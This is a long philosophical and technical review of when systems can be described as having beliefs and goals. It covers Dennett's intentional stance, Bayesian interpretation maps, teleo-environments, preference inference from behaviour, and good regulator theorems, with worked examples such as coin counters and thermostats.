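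Bennett's "unity condition", proposed in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, allows us to explain a set of a system's responses by beliefs and goals only if no single mechanistic generalisation covers them all. The condition rules out a thermostat, whose behaviour we can fully describe by saying that the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. It also rules out a chameleon's fly-catching if one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the movement of the chameleon's tongue. Bennett thinks most people would react to discovering such a mechanism by saying, "Oh, so that's all it was!" An animal that runs, climbs, swims or digs for its food, guided by various sights, smells and sounds, easily meets the condition. Bennett treats this as a matter of degree, but insists that it depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone has found it, so the clock fails the test for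 both the neighbour and the clockmaker.

The blob is harder to classify. Each release has only an angle and a speed, and the scientist wants to predict which of two directions the blob will move. Bennett lets a single mechanism have a few adjustable settings, so if one procedure inside the blob converts angle and speed into a direction, he may have to treat the blob like the chameleon. But the releases that require a move to the left may have only the ball's destination in common, and he thinks this sort of unity does justify talk of goals. We would have to look inside the blob to decide between these descriptions.

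I think Bennett's test is the better guide to which systems really have goals, because it doesn't count our ignorance as evidence that a system has them. But McGregor and Chrisley are asking when it makes sense for a particular observer to explain a system by its beliefs and goals, and the answer to that has to depend on what the observer knows.

### The clever blob

Once the box has closed, the blob receives no information about the ball's path, yet in ordinary trials the blob still goes to the correct chute. McGregor and Chrisley point out that the blob must therefore be able to use the ball's initial movement to predict where it will exit, despite the rugged slope in between.

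The ultra-scientist can't tell at a glance where the ball will go. The blob is better at this than she is, which is partly why she needs the goal to explain what it does. With a fast simulation of the slope, she might no longer need the goal, even though the blob would not have changed. McGregor and Chrisley leave the relation between a theorist's limits and a system's abilities to later research, but they already treat the need for a goal-based explanation as a feature of the theorist and the system together.

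The blob could simply be using a stored table that matches each release in the experiment to a chute. That table might be useless for a new release, so the scientist needs some reason to think the blob's successes are not a coincidence before she extrapolates from them.

Bennett illustrates the difficulty with an example. Of the cities Joe knows, he hates exactly those with a ward system of government, but he has about forty unrelated reasons, so the pattern gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city. Similarly, if an animal just happened to have many separate mechanisms that each help it get food, we couldn't infer from some of them that it has others. The inference is reasonable if natural selection preserved the mechanisms because they got food, or if the animal learns from its successes. McGregor and Chrisley say they have not explained why systems that meet their conditions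 exist, so they don't say which of these, if either, is true of the blob.

### An observer without limits

Dennett's Martians, who can predict a stockbroker's every movement by physics, come from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Dennett was trying to explain why a lectern doesn't count as a believer. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett answers that we gain nothing from this, because we already knew what the lectern would do. But a Martian already knows what a person will do. If that is why the lectern isn't a believer, people seem to have beliefs for us but not for the Martians.

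Besides pointing to the patterns the Martians would miss, Dennett argues that they must have the concept of belief. If they observe, predict and communicate, they must take the intentional stance towards themselves, though they might fail to take it towards us. A member of his audience in Oxford pointed out that a Martian could calculate in advance what a human competitor in a predicting contest would say, and so would not be surprised by it. Dennett grants this but thinks the Martian would still be baffled that someone so cut off from the relevant events could get the answer right.

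The ultra-scientist is nearly the Martian's opposite, since she knows very little about what she studies but can reason from outcomes. The comparison is therefore awkward for McGregor and Chrisley, because a Martian who can easily compute every movement has no practical need to refer to the blob's goal, so the second condition is never met for him. They can borrow part of Dennett's reply and say that a Martian who computed every trial correctly, without noticing that the blob goes left after exactly those releases that normally send the ball left, would have missed something true.

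### Whether Dennett's definition is circular

McGregor and Chrisley think Dennett's account is circular. He defines the intentional stance in terms of belief and desire, and a believer in terms of the stance. His earlier paper, *Intentional Systems* (1971), has the same structure, since it defines such systems as those we can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Someone who didn't already know what a belief was could not learn it from these definitions.

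Dennett's comparison with astrology gives him a partial defence. If astrological predictions worked for some people, he says, we could call those people astrological systems. We could learn the method by asking astrologers and watching them, without first having a theory of why it works. In the same way, we can identify the intentional stance as something people do, and check its predictions against events we describe without mentioning beliefs, such as a car pulling into a drive. This gives us a usable test for believers, but it doesn't tell us in physical terms what a belief is, and the instructions for using the stance still rely on an idea of rationality. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) notes that Dennett leaves a full account of rational behaviour to a new kind of theory.

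Behaviourists, who define mental states by dispositions to behave, have a related problem. They can't say what somebody who believes there is beer in the fridge will do without mentioning what she wants, and they can't define her desires without mentioning her beliefs. *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* (Schlosser, 2020) describes the standard functionalist solution, called a Ramsey sentence. Functionalists replace the mental words in a theory with variables and claim that there are states related to one another, to input and to behaviour in the ways the theory describes. Belief and desire are then defined together. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can do the same if they let the variables range over whatever causes the dispositions. This commits them to a claim about causes inside the system, which Dennett's test was meant to avoid.

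One could also refuse to define belief. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that insisting on a definition that settles every possible case can destroy them unfairly. This seems a good reason to keep using the word "belief" without a definition, but it does not explain which physical facts make the approximate theory a good one.

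McGregor and Chrisley's argument does better here, because they describe the blob, the box and the field without mental terms. They say their approach could "at least potentially" explain intentionality in natural terms. But their second condition refers to what is most practical for a theorist, whom they describe in mental terms, and they set aside the regress this starts. They show how a reasoner can get from physics to belief-like explanations of other things, but they don't show how a physical world can contain reasoners.

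They also leave open what is inside the system. A blob with a stored table and a blob that simulated the slope would miss the diverted ball in the same way, and the scientist would be equally justified in saying that either one behaved as if the field were off.

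## How many systems can be described as having beliefs and goals

The argument for attributing beliefs to the blob did not rely on its internal workings. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) instead suppose that an observer already knows a system's possible internal states and how each input changes them. They ask when she can consistently interpret those states as beliefs.

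### A machine that counts heads and tails

To give such a reading, the observer needs an interpretation map, which is a rule that assigns a belief to each internal state. A belief here is a set of probabilities, such as a 70% probability of rain. She also needs a model of the hidden facts that the beliefs concern and of how those facts produce the machine's inputs. She may choose the map and the model as she likes, subject to one condition: after each input, the belief that the map assigns to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule requires. If the hidden facts don't change, this means that for every hypothesis *h*:

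(belief in *h* before the input) × (probability of the input if *h* is true) = (overall probability of the input) × (belief in *h* after the input)

Take a machine with two counters that both start at 1. The first goes up by one each time a coin lands heads, and the second goes up by one each time it lands tails. The observer can read the counts as a belief about the coin's bias, meaning its chance *h* of landing heads. At the start, the map assigns equal probability to every bias. When the counters show *i* and *j*, the map makes the probability of each bias proportional to *h*^(*i*−1) × (1−*h*)^(*j*−1), which statisticians call a beta distribution.

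After two heads and a tail, the counters show 3 and 2. The belief is proportional to *h*²(1−*h*), which gives the next toss a 3/5 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by *h*, making it proportional to *h*³(1−*h*). The map assigns this same belief to the counts 4 and 2. The match holds for every pair of counts and either input, so the interpretation is consistent even though the machine only adds one to a counter.

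The condition constrains only the machine, so its surroundings can be anything. If somebody feeds it strictly alternating heads and tails, the counters work as before, and the observer can still say that the machine believes it is seeing independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. This belief is false but consistent. Virgo and colleagues want the condition to allow such beliefs, because a system that reasons well in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences fail.

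### Another belief for the same machine

A simpler machine stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Virgo and colleagues interpret it as deciding between two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads three times in four or only one time in four. If the machine starts with even odds, each head triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail divides them by three, so it needs to store only the difference.

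The two-counter machine can also be read in this second way, because its two counts determine the difference between them. This reading is as consistent as the first, but the two can attribute very different beliefs to the machine. Suppose it has counted 300 heads and 299 tails. On the first reading, it is nearly certain that the coin is close to fair, and it expects heads next with a probability of about 50%. On the second, it is 75% confident that the coin strongly favours heads, and it expects heads next with a probability of 62.5%. The machine makes no bets, so nothing it does favours either reading.

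Virgo and colleagues accept that a system's dynamics can't settle which interpretation is right. They leave open whether something outside the system could, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for. They have shown when an observer may treat a state as having a certain content, but not what content the state actually has.

### How much the condition rules out

Every machine has at least a trivial interpretation, in which the model allows only one possibility and every state therefore carries the same belief. Some machines have only trivial interpretations. Suppose that noise could take a machine from any state to any other, whatever the input. Under Bayes' rule, an old belief and an input that the old belief allowed determine a single new belief, so every state the machine might move to must carry that belief. Since the machine might move to any state, all its states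 must carry the same belief.

The size of the chance makes no difference to this argument. If the two-counter machine had a one-in-a-trillion chance at each toss of jumping to an arbitrary pair of counts, it could no longer be described as having any beliefs about the coin, even though at one toss per second it would typically count correctly for about 30,000 years. Real circuits and brains are noisy, so the exact condition may well exclude the systems we most want to describe. Virgo and colleagues think similar conditions should exist for approximate reasoning, but they don't provide any.

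The condition allows any change of belief after an event that had zero probability, because Bayes' rule doesn't define what to believe in that case. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine with three states, which they interpret as being undecided between two hypotheses, certain of the first, and certain of the second. When the machine is certain of the first, an input that only the second could produce can move it to any state, even at random, and the interpretation remains consistent. A machine can therefore respond to an input in any way and still count as a perfect Bayesian, as long as the observer interprets it as having given that input zero probability.

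### Adding actions and goals

The coin counter can be interpreted as having beliefs, but it doesn't act on them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the approach to machines with outputs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to state a problem for an agent that can't see everything relevant. It specifies hidden states, how actions change them, what inputs the agent receives, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. An observer can interpret a machine as solving such a problem if the beliefs attributed to it change as Bayes' rule requires and its output is always the best action given those beliefs, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones.

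Their worked example adapts a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as its probability that the first of two hidden states obtains. It takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. They list these rewards:

| | First hidden state | Second hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Action 2 | 0 | −3 |

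This example seems to contain a mistake. When the number is 1, the machine is certain of the first hidden state, yet it takes the action worth 0 over the action worth 4, and no later gain could make up the difference. Its choices make sense if the figures are costs, and the title of Sondik's paper calls them costs. Reversing the signs repairs the example. The mistake was easy to make because nothing in the machine marks the figures as good or bad. The machine never observes the rewards, which Biehl and Virgo say need to exist only in the mathematical sense.

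The same is true of the hidden states and sometimes even of the actions. A machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it believes it is influencing the world.

Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with Dennett's. Dennett asks whether treating a system as rational improves our predictions of it, whereas they ask only whether the interpretation is consistent with the system's physical dynamics. Consistency is much easier to achieve, and two later papers show how easy it is.

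### A description for every system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system from the outside, by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history of inputs and actions. A policy is more than a record of behaviour because it also covers situations the system never meets.

A teleo-environment is a supposed environment that responds to the system's actions with inputs, together with a success signal that the system can't detect. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no other policy would have a better chance of producing success at least once. The supposed environment stands for how the system takes the world to be, and success stands for its goal.

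Every system can be described as having beliefs and a goal. In an environment where success is impossible, all policies do equally badly, so all of them are optimal. Because this trivial interpretation fits every system, it can't be used to predict what any of them will do. A more informative description uses a teleo-environment that specifies the policy, meaning that this policy and no other is optimal for it. An observer could then work out everything the system would do from its beliefs and goal alone. McGregor and colleagues show that all deterministic systems, and no others, have such a description, whether or not they are real agents.

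McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove this by constructing an environment for any given deterministic policy. As long as the system does exactly what the policy would do, the environment supplies a random input at each step and has a 3/4 chance of producing success. Once the system departs from the policy, the environment never produces success again.

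A system that follows the policy forever will succeed with probability 1, since the chance of failing every time shrinks towards zero. A system that departs on its third action gets only three chances, so it fails with a probability of 1/64. An earlier departure carries a larger risk and a later one a smaller risk, but the risk is never zero. (If success were certain at some step, the system could do as it liked afterwards, and the policy would no longer be the only optimal one.)

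A random policy can't be the only optimal policy. If a system tosses a coin to choose between two courses of action, its chance of success is the average of their chances, so one of them must do at least as well as the coin toss.

On this construction, an alarm clock rings at seven because it wants to succeed and believes that doing anything else would make success permanently impossible. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief would rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent. But the construction shows that we can't detect agents just by looking for behaviour that is optimal for some task.

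Decision theorists have results that look similar. For instance, if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain rules, we can represent her as ranking the gambles by their expected value on some scale. The possible scales differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but teleo-environments that specify the same policy can be of very different kinds. Another difference, as McGregor and colleagues point out, is that the classical results take the person's preferences as given, whereas an observer who has only her behaviour must work out her preferences and beliefs together.

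### Beliefs that depend on the goal

McGregor and colleagues find that attributed beliefs follow a modified form of Bayesian updating as the system acts and receives inputs. In their example, an agent's first step succeeds with probability 0.9, and the agent enters environment X. Otherwise the step fails, and the agent enters environment Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, but only action B brings success in Y. The agent can't distinguish X from Y with its sensors.

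An onlooker who applied Bayes' rule would conclude that the agent is probably in X. But the agent's goal is to succeed at least once, and if it is in X, it has already done so. Choosing A gives it a 90% chance of success, while choosing B makes success certain. The best agent therefore always chooses B, as if it were sure it was in Y.

McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding rule value-laden filtering. The observer updates the beliefs attributed to the agent using what the agent did and sensed, and also assumes that the agent has not yet succeeded, even though it may have. They prove that beliefs updated this way always remain permissible for an agent with an optimal policy.

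The observer can also keep ordinary updating by redescribing the goal so that success can happen only once. The agent then has a 90% belief that it is in X, where it has nothing left to gain, and a 10% belief that it is in Y, where B will work, so it still chooses B. The agent's actions are the same under both descriptions, even though it thinks Y is unlikely under this one and is certain it is in Y under the other. We could ask a person to bet on where she is, but the bet would give her something new to gain, so the observer would have a new goal and a new piece of behaviour to describe.

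### Rocks and finite automata

Philosophers have faced a related problem in explaining what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

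Suppose we want a rock to implement an automaton that switches between states A and B each minute for seven minutes. The rock is always changing slightly as its surroundings act on it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can therefore label the physical states it passes through in odd-numbered minutes "A" and those in even-numbered minutes "B". Under this labelling, the rock alternates between A and B as the automaton requires.

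David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system implements an automaton only if it would still have followed the automaton's rules under other circumstances. The rules specify what follows state A whenever the automaton is in A, but Putnam's labels cover only the states that the rock actually passed through. If something had jolted the rock in the second minute, its new states would have had no labels. Chalmers also found that this requirement isn't enough by itself, because any object that contains a clock and a dial that stays where it is set can meet it for automata without inputs. He therefore turned to automata whose states have several parts, and required each part to correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

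The results about beliefs and goals don't rely on Putnam's trick, because they already account for what the system would have done in other circumstances. An interpretation map has to work for every state and every possible transition, and a policy covers inputs that the system never receives. Even with these constraints, too many descriptions fit. Chalmers's requirement about parts is more promising, because a description must then match the structure of the system. The alarm clock has no part that corresponds to its supposed fear of losing its last chance. But an observer has to look inside the system to apply such a requirement, so she is no longer relying on behaviour alone.

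### Preferences and irrationality

McGregor and colleagues assume that the system is rational and let its beliefs and goal vary together. Engineers who try to infer what people want from their behaviour usually hold more fixed. In inverse reinforcement learning, they generally take the environment as known and look for a reward that would explain the behaviour. Because people make mistakes, the engineers also need to assume something about how well people pursue their rewards.

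Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without that last assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into actions. Suppose that Anna takes the stairs to her office every morning although the lift is working. Each of these pairs predicts exactly what she does:

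| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pursues the reward perfectly | Taking the stairs |
| Does whatever is worst for the reward | Avoiding the stairs |
| Takes the stairs whatever the reward is | None |
| Pursues the reward, but panics in small spaces | Getting to the office quickly |

The last pair might be the correct description of Anna. If so, a helpful machine should offer her a faster route without a lift, whereas the first pair implies that it should leave her to enjoy the stairs. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't help us decide between them. We can turn a short program that reproduces Anna's behaviour into any of the first three pairs by adding a few lines. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward reproduces it. The first three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be, and the last one, which has to separate what Anna wants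 from what gets in her way, may well be more complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour requires assumptions about what is rational or desirable, and that no amount of behaviour can supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, for example when they take a scream in a lift as fear rather than delight. This may be why the problem rarely bothers anyone outside theoretical work.

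### Using the limits of the system

Nearly everything can be described as having beliefs and goals, so the useful question is which descriptions are better than others. McGregor and colleagues admit their framework can't yet answer it. They suspect the answer will come from bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power.

The standard example is the absent-minded driver, from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver will pass two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he has to follow the same rule at both. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. Suppose instead that he drives on with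 probability *p*. His expected payoff is:

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is greatest when *p* is 2/3. He should leave the road with probability 1/3 at each exit, which gives him an expected payoff of 4/3.

McGregor and colleagues use a variant in which there are infinitely many exits and only taking the second counts as a success. A driver without memory does best by leaving at each exit with probability 1/2, which succeeds a quarter of the time. This random policy is the only optimal one available to him. Limits on memory thus change which systems a description can specify.

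They also disrupt belief updating. If the driver updated his beliefs after passing the first exit, he would always leave at the next one. But he follows the same rule as before, so he leaves only half the time. The observer can still attribute the original problem to him as a whole, but she can't treat him as learning from his progress along the road.

Limits like these could help to rank descriptions, because a system with little memory can't follow an arbitrarily complicated policy. Suppose simple beliefs and a simple goal explain behaviour that would otherwise need a large lookup table. If the system has no room for the table, that counts in favour of the description with beliefs and a goal. But the observer has to know how much memory the system has, which she learns by examining its mechanism or history.

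McGregor and colleagues also can't distinguish between beliefs that describe the same state of the world, and memory doesn't address this limit. For example, a person can believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of their number is 49. The researchers expect that telling these beliefs apart would require an account of how a system processes information, which would also help to explain the system's delays and errors.

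### Tying beliefs to the actual environment

Another way to reduce the number of descriptions is to require that a system's model of the world match the world it lives in. Work on the free energy principle generally takes this approach. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the principle to describe brains and other systems as if they were making inferences about their surroundings. According to McGregor and colleagues, work based on it tends to look for a single privileged belief for each internal state and to relate that belief to the actual or typical environment.

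This requires facts about the surroundings as well as the system, and Virgo and colleagues note that current versions also require their joint statistics to remain stable over time. A drawback, as Biehl and Virgo observe, is that a model derived from the system's actual environment can't differ from that environment. The coin counter could not then wrongly model its alternating inputs as independent tosses. McGregor and Chrisley avoid this problem by appealing to what is typical, but then the observer has to decide which trials to count.

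### Descriptions that save effort

Dennett himself answers that a good description compresses the facts. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he holds that data contain a pattern if they can be described more efficiently than by listing every item. He allows the description to contain errors if it saves enough effort to make up for them. By this standard, describing the alarm clock as afraid of failure does badly, because we have to state everything the clock will do in order to state what it believes, which saves nothing. The statement that the blob ends up under the ball's chute does much better, since it replaces a long list of release settings.

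The number of bits we save by describing a pattern depends on how we encode it. Suppose a picture contains 900 black or white dots. A plain list takes 900 bits, one per dot. If the dots form regular stripes with 1% exceptions, we can describe the stripes and then list the nine exceptions at about 10 bits each, which takes far fewer bits than the plain list. If a quarter of the dots are exceptions, listing them separately takes about 2,250 bits, far more than the plain list, but a more efficient code could record them in about 730. An observer using the more efficient code would therefore have reason to describe the stripes, while an observer who lists each exception separately would not, even though both see the same stripes.

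Dennett accepts that two observers may see different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one with fewer errors. Even so, requiring a description to compress the data rules out many descriptions. No reasonable code will make a description of the clock's imaginary fear shorter than "it rings at seven". A code designed for the purpose could, so the observer needs to choose a language for her descriptions before she starts.

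### Agents and devices

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg (2018) turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by what it is trying to optimise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour. They demonstrate the method on the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

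As a simplified example, suppose an object on a grid of 100 cells takes ten steps, each to one of four neighbouring cells, and stops. Its path is the only shortest route around some obstacles to the cell where it stops. An agent taking the shortest route to its goal, with all 100 cells equally likely to be that goal, would follow this path with a probability of about 1 in 100. A device moving at random would follow it with a probability of about 1 in a million. An observer who initially considered the two equally likely should now think the object is about ten thousand times more likely to be the agent than the device.

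But random movement is a weak alternative to compare with an agent. A device that follows the wall on its left might produce the same path every time, and if the observer had assigned that rule 1/100 of the probability she gave to devices, the odds would be even again. To tell the two apart, she would have to move the obstacles and see whether the object still reached the same cell. The calculation also depends on the assumption that an agent would have correct beliefs about the grid's layout, since an agent with mistaken beliefs could explain almost any path.

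McGregor and colleagues point out that this method relies on well-defined classes of agents and devices to begin with, and they think their results cast doubt on whether observers can tell the two apart by behaviour, even in principle. The doubt is fair if "agent" means anything that is optimal for some task. It has less force against Orseau and colleagues, who call their definition relative, because any sensible observer would assign very little probability to the imaginary environment that punishes every departure. The observer still has to decide how much probability to assign, and she can't determine that from the behaviour she is studying.

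### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) treats goal-directedness as something a system can have more or less of. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with some degree of reliability than by guessing at random among the available actions.

A mouse repeatedly chooses between two tunnels, one of which leads to cheese. If it always goes to the cheese, assuming that its goal is cheese lets us predict every choice, a gain of one bit per choice over random guessing. The gain falls to about 0.28 bits if the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and to zero if it goes there half the time. The gain is also zero if the mouse's choices don't affect whether it gets cheese, because the goal then gives us no reason to expect one choice over another.

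This works well when we already have a goal in mind. If we don't, we can search a range of goals for the one with the highest score, but the result depends heavily on the range. If the range includes goals that refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic system, including the alarm clock, can get the maximum score, because one of the possible goals is to do what the system does. Limiting the range to outcomes in the surroundings, such as who gets the cheese, removes that particular goal.

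To calculate the score, the observer also has to know how the system's actions affect those outcomes, which may require experiments on the surroundings. The score compares the goal's predictions with random guessing, so a high score doesn't show that the goal predicts better than a simple mechanical rule would. A mouse that always turns towards the stronger smell would get the maximum score in these tunnels, and so would a toy on wheels with a chemical sensor.

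## Whether a successful regulator must have a model of its environment

A thermostat holds a room near a set temperature, and the kidneys help keep the water content of the blood steady. In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, both count as regulators. If a system needed a model of what it was regulating in order to regulate it well, an observer could infer from the system's success that it had something like beliefs. Several theorems appear to support this inference, but the meaning of "model" differs between them.

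### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) makes the best-known case that a successful regulator must have a model of its environment. Engineers had treated modelling as optional, but Conant and Ashby thought they had proved it necessary, both for a person designing a regulator of airport traffic and for a brain keeping an organism alive.

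Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary from shot to shot. Events in the hunter's brain, together with the movements of the bird and the gun, determine whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy or, roughly, when they vary as little as possible. This measures constancy rather than success in the ordinary sense, since a hunter who always misses also has perfectly constant outcomes.

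Their theorem concerns the simplest of the regulators that do best by this measure. Such a regulator always takes the same action in response to the same event in the rest of the system. Suppose a controller keeps a greenhouse at the right temperature by running a fan in hot weather and either of two identical heaters in cold weather. If it chooses a heater at random, it does as well as possible but is more complex than it needs to be. A controller that always uses the left heater does equally well and is simpler, because it always responds to the same weather in the same way.

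The proof shows that we can simplify any optimal regulator in this way. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event with actions that lead to different outcomes. By taking one action more often and the other less often, it could make some outcomes more common and others rarer, which would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in response to an event must therefore produce the same outcome, and we can have it always take just one of them without changing that outcome.

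Conant and Ashby count the greenhouse controller's table as a model of the weather because it assigns an action to each event. They admit that the coin-tossing controller is equally good without being a model, and call regulators like it unnecessarily complex. Their title leaves out this exception. It also uses "model" in a very weak sense. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the table may assign the same action to every event. A shutter that is always closed would therefore count as a model of the sun's daily movement, because it keeps a darkroom dark at noon and at midnight.

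In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth says that *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. On his reading, the proof shows only that the best regulator without needless noise is equivalent to one that works out the system's state and then chooses its action based on that state. The regulator need not do this internally. Wentworth's repaired theorem does require an internal model, because the regulator must store its observations before it learns which of many tasks it faces, and so must keep all the information that could matter to any of them.

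Conant and Ashby's example of a cow comes closer to what people usually expect a model to do. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. Cold air on the skin prompts a response before the blood has cooled, as if the cow had predicted the air's effect. The theorem applies to both arrangements, so a regulator can be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense without predicting anything.

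### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result called the internal model principle. Suppose a regular swell would roll a ship every ten seconds, and a controller moves a pair of fins to keep the deck level. Once the deck is level, the controller has no error left to respond to, yet the fins must keep moving in time with the swell. Something in the controller must therefore produce the same ten-second cycle on its own.

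*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind a general version of the principle. Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, which here is the ship.

- The environment disturbs the plant, and neither the plant nor the controller affects the environment in return.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
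- Once the system is on target, the controller runs on its own, and its changes no longer depend on what it senses.
- On target, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

They use "model" to mean a simplified copy of how a system changes. A twelve-hour clock models the time of day in this sense. Each time corresponds to one position of the hands, although 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. share a position. We get the same result whether we let an hour pass and then look up the position, or look up the position and then move the hands forward an hour.

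Baltieri and colleagues show that the controller models the whole system, itself included, even without the one-to-one match between environment and system. Concluding that it models the environment alone requires assuming that match, which they find hard to motivate. They also consider it a strong assumption that the controller runs on its own. If there is noise and the target allows a margin for error, a controller has to keep responding to what it senses to stay within that margin.

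They then reverse the model to get beliefs. When the clock's hands show three, we can interpret the clock as believing that it is 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. An hour later the hands show four, and we interpret the clock as believing that it is 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., which is what a reasoner with the earlier belief should conclude. Each belief is a list of possible times without probabilities. No two beliefs share a time, because the hands have only one position at each time of day.

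Observations make no difference to them either. This interpretation gives the clock a model that is vaguer than the real passage of time, in which 3 a.m. can be followed by either 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. Someone reasoning with this model would gain nothing from being told that it was 3 a.m. The clock is an odd sort of believer and a poor guide to animals and robots, which depend on their senses throughout a task.

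### Regulation by coupled machines

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that also covers agents that keep responding to their sensors and can detect only part of their surroundings. They treat the agent and its environment as two machines that run in steps. Each step has three parts:

1. The agent's state determines its action.
2. The action and the environment's state determine the environment's new state and what the agent's sensor reads.
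3. The reading and the agent's state determine the agent's new state.

Nothing is left to chance, so the joint state of the two machines at one step determines every later joint state.

One example is a simple thermostat with two states, on and off. At each step, its heating system adds one degree to the room if the thermostat is on and removes one degree if it is off. The sensor then reads low at 19 degrees or below and high at 20 or above. A low reading switches the thermostat on and a high reading switches it off.

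The observer specifies a good set, the joint states she counts as acceptable. Here she accepts any whole-degree temperature from 18 to 21, whether the thermostat is on or off. A good set can also restrict the agent's own state, so the definition covers an animal that regulates its body temperature as well as a device that regulates a room's.

| Thermostat and room now | Reading after the room changes | Thermostat and room next |
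|---|---|---|
| On at 18 | 19, low | On at 19 |
| On at 19 | 20, high | Off at 20 |
| On at 20 | 21, high | Off at 21 |
| On at 21 | 22, high | Off at 22, outside the good set |
| Off at 18 | 17, low | On at 17, outside the good set |
| Off at 19 | 18, low | On at 18 |
| Off at 20 | 19, low | On at 19 |
| Off at 21 | 20, high | Off at 20 |

Starting in the good set is not enough, because two of its joint states lead to the room becoming too hot or too cold. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set as one or more good joint states that the system never leaves once it is in the set. An agent is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set.

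If we remove "on at 21" and "off at 18" from the table, each of the six remaining joint states leads to another of the six. These six are the largest regulating set. The smallest contains only "on at 19" and "off at 20", which alternate indefinitely.

### From a regulating set to beliefs

To find the thermostat's beliefs, we group the regulating set by the thermostat's state. In the largest regulating set, "on" occurs with temperatures of 18, 19 and 20, and "off" with 19, 20 and 21. On this interpretation, when the thermostat is on, it believes the temperature is 18, 19 or 20, and when it is off, it believes the temperature is 19, 20 or 21.

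Virgo and colleagues call such an assignment a consistent belief map if the beliefs change as those of a careful reasoner would. Like the clock's beliefs, these have no probabilities, so they are simpler than those an observer can attribute to the coin-counting machine. The reasoner begins with a list of states the environment might be in. She works out where each would lead, given her action, and crosses out any result that conflicts with the sensor reading. She may forget some of what she has learned, which puts possibilities back on the list, but she may never leave out a state that is still possible.

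The thermostat passes this test. Suppose it is on and its belief is {18, 19, 20}. One step of heating raises these temperatures to 19, 20 and 21.

- If the sensor reads high, the temperature must be 20 or 21. The thermostat goes off, and its new belief {19, 20, 21} includes both.
- If the sensor reads low, the temperature must be 19. The thermostat stays on, and its belief {18, 19, 20} includes that.

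In both cases the reasoner could have ruled out more than the thermostat does. A device with only two states cannot record that the temperature is exactly 19, so it loses that information. The check works the same way when the thermostat is initially off.

The two-state cycle gives the same device different beliefs. When it is on, it is certain that the temperature is 19, and when it is off, it is certain that it is 20. No forgetting is needed, because heating raises the temperature from 19 to 20 and cooling lowers it back to 19.

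We can add "on at 18" to the cycle, alone or with "off at 19", or add neither. Independently, we can add "off at 21", alone or with "on at 20", or add neither. These choices produce nine regulating sets. Each set gives the thermostat different beliefs, although its wiring and behaviour stay the same.

The thermostat also needs a goal. For each of the agent's states, the observer lists the states of the environment in which its goal is met. For this thermostat, the list is 18 to 21 in both of its states. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a subjective good regulator if its beliefs always imply that its goal is being met. They also require that, in at least one of its states, the agent considers at least one state of the environment possible.

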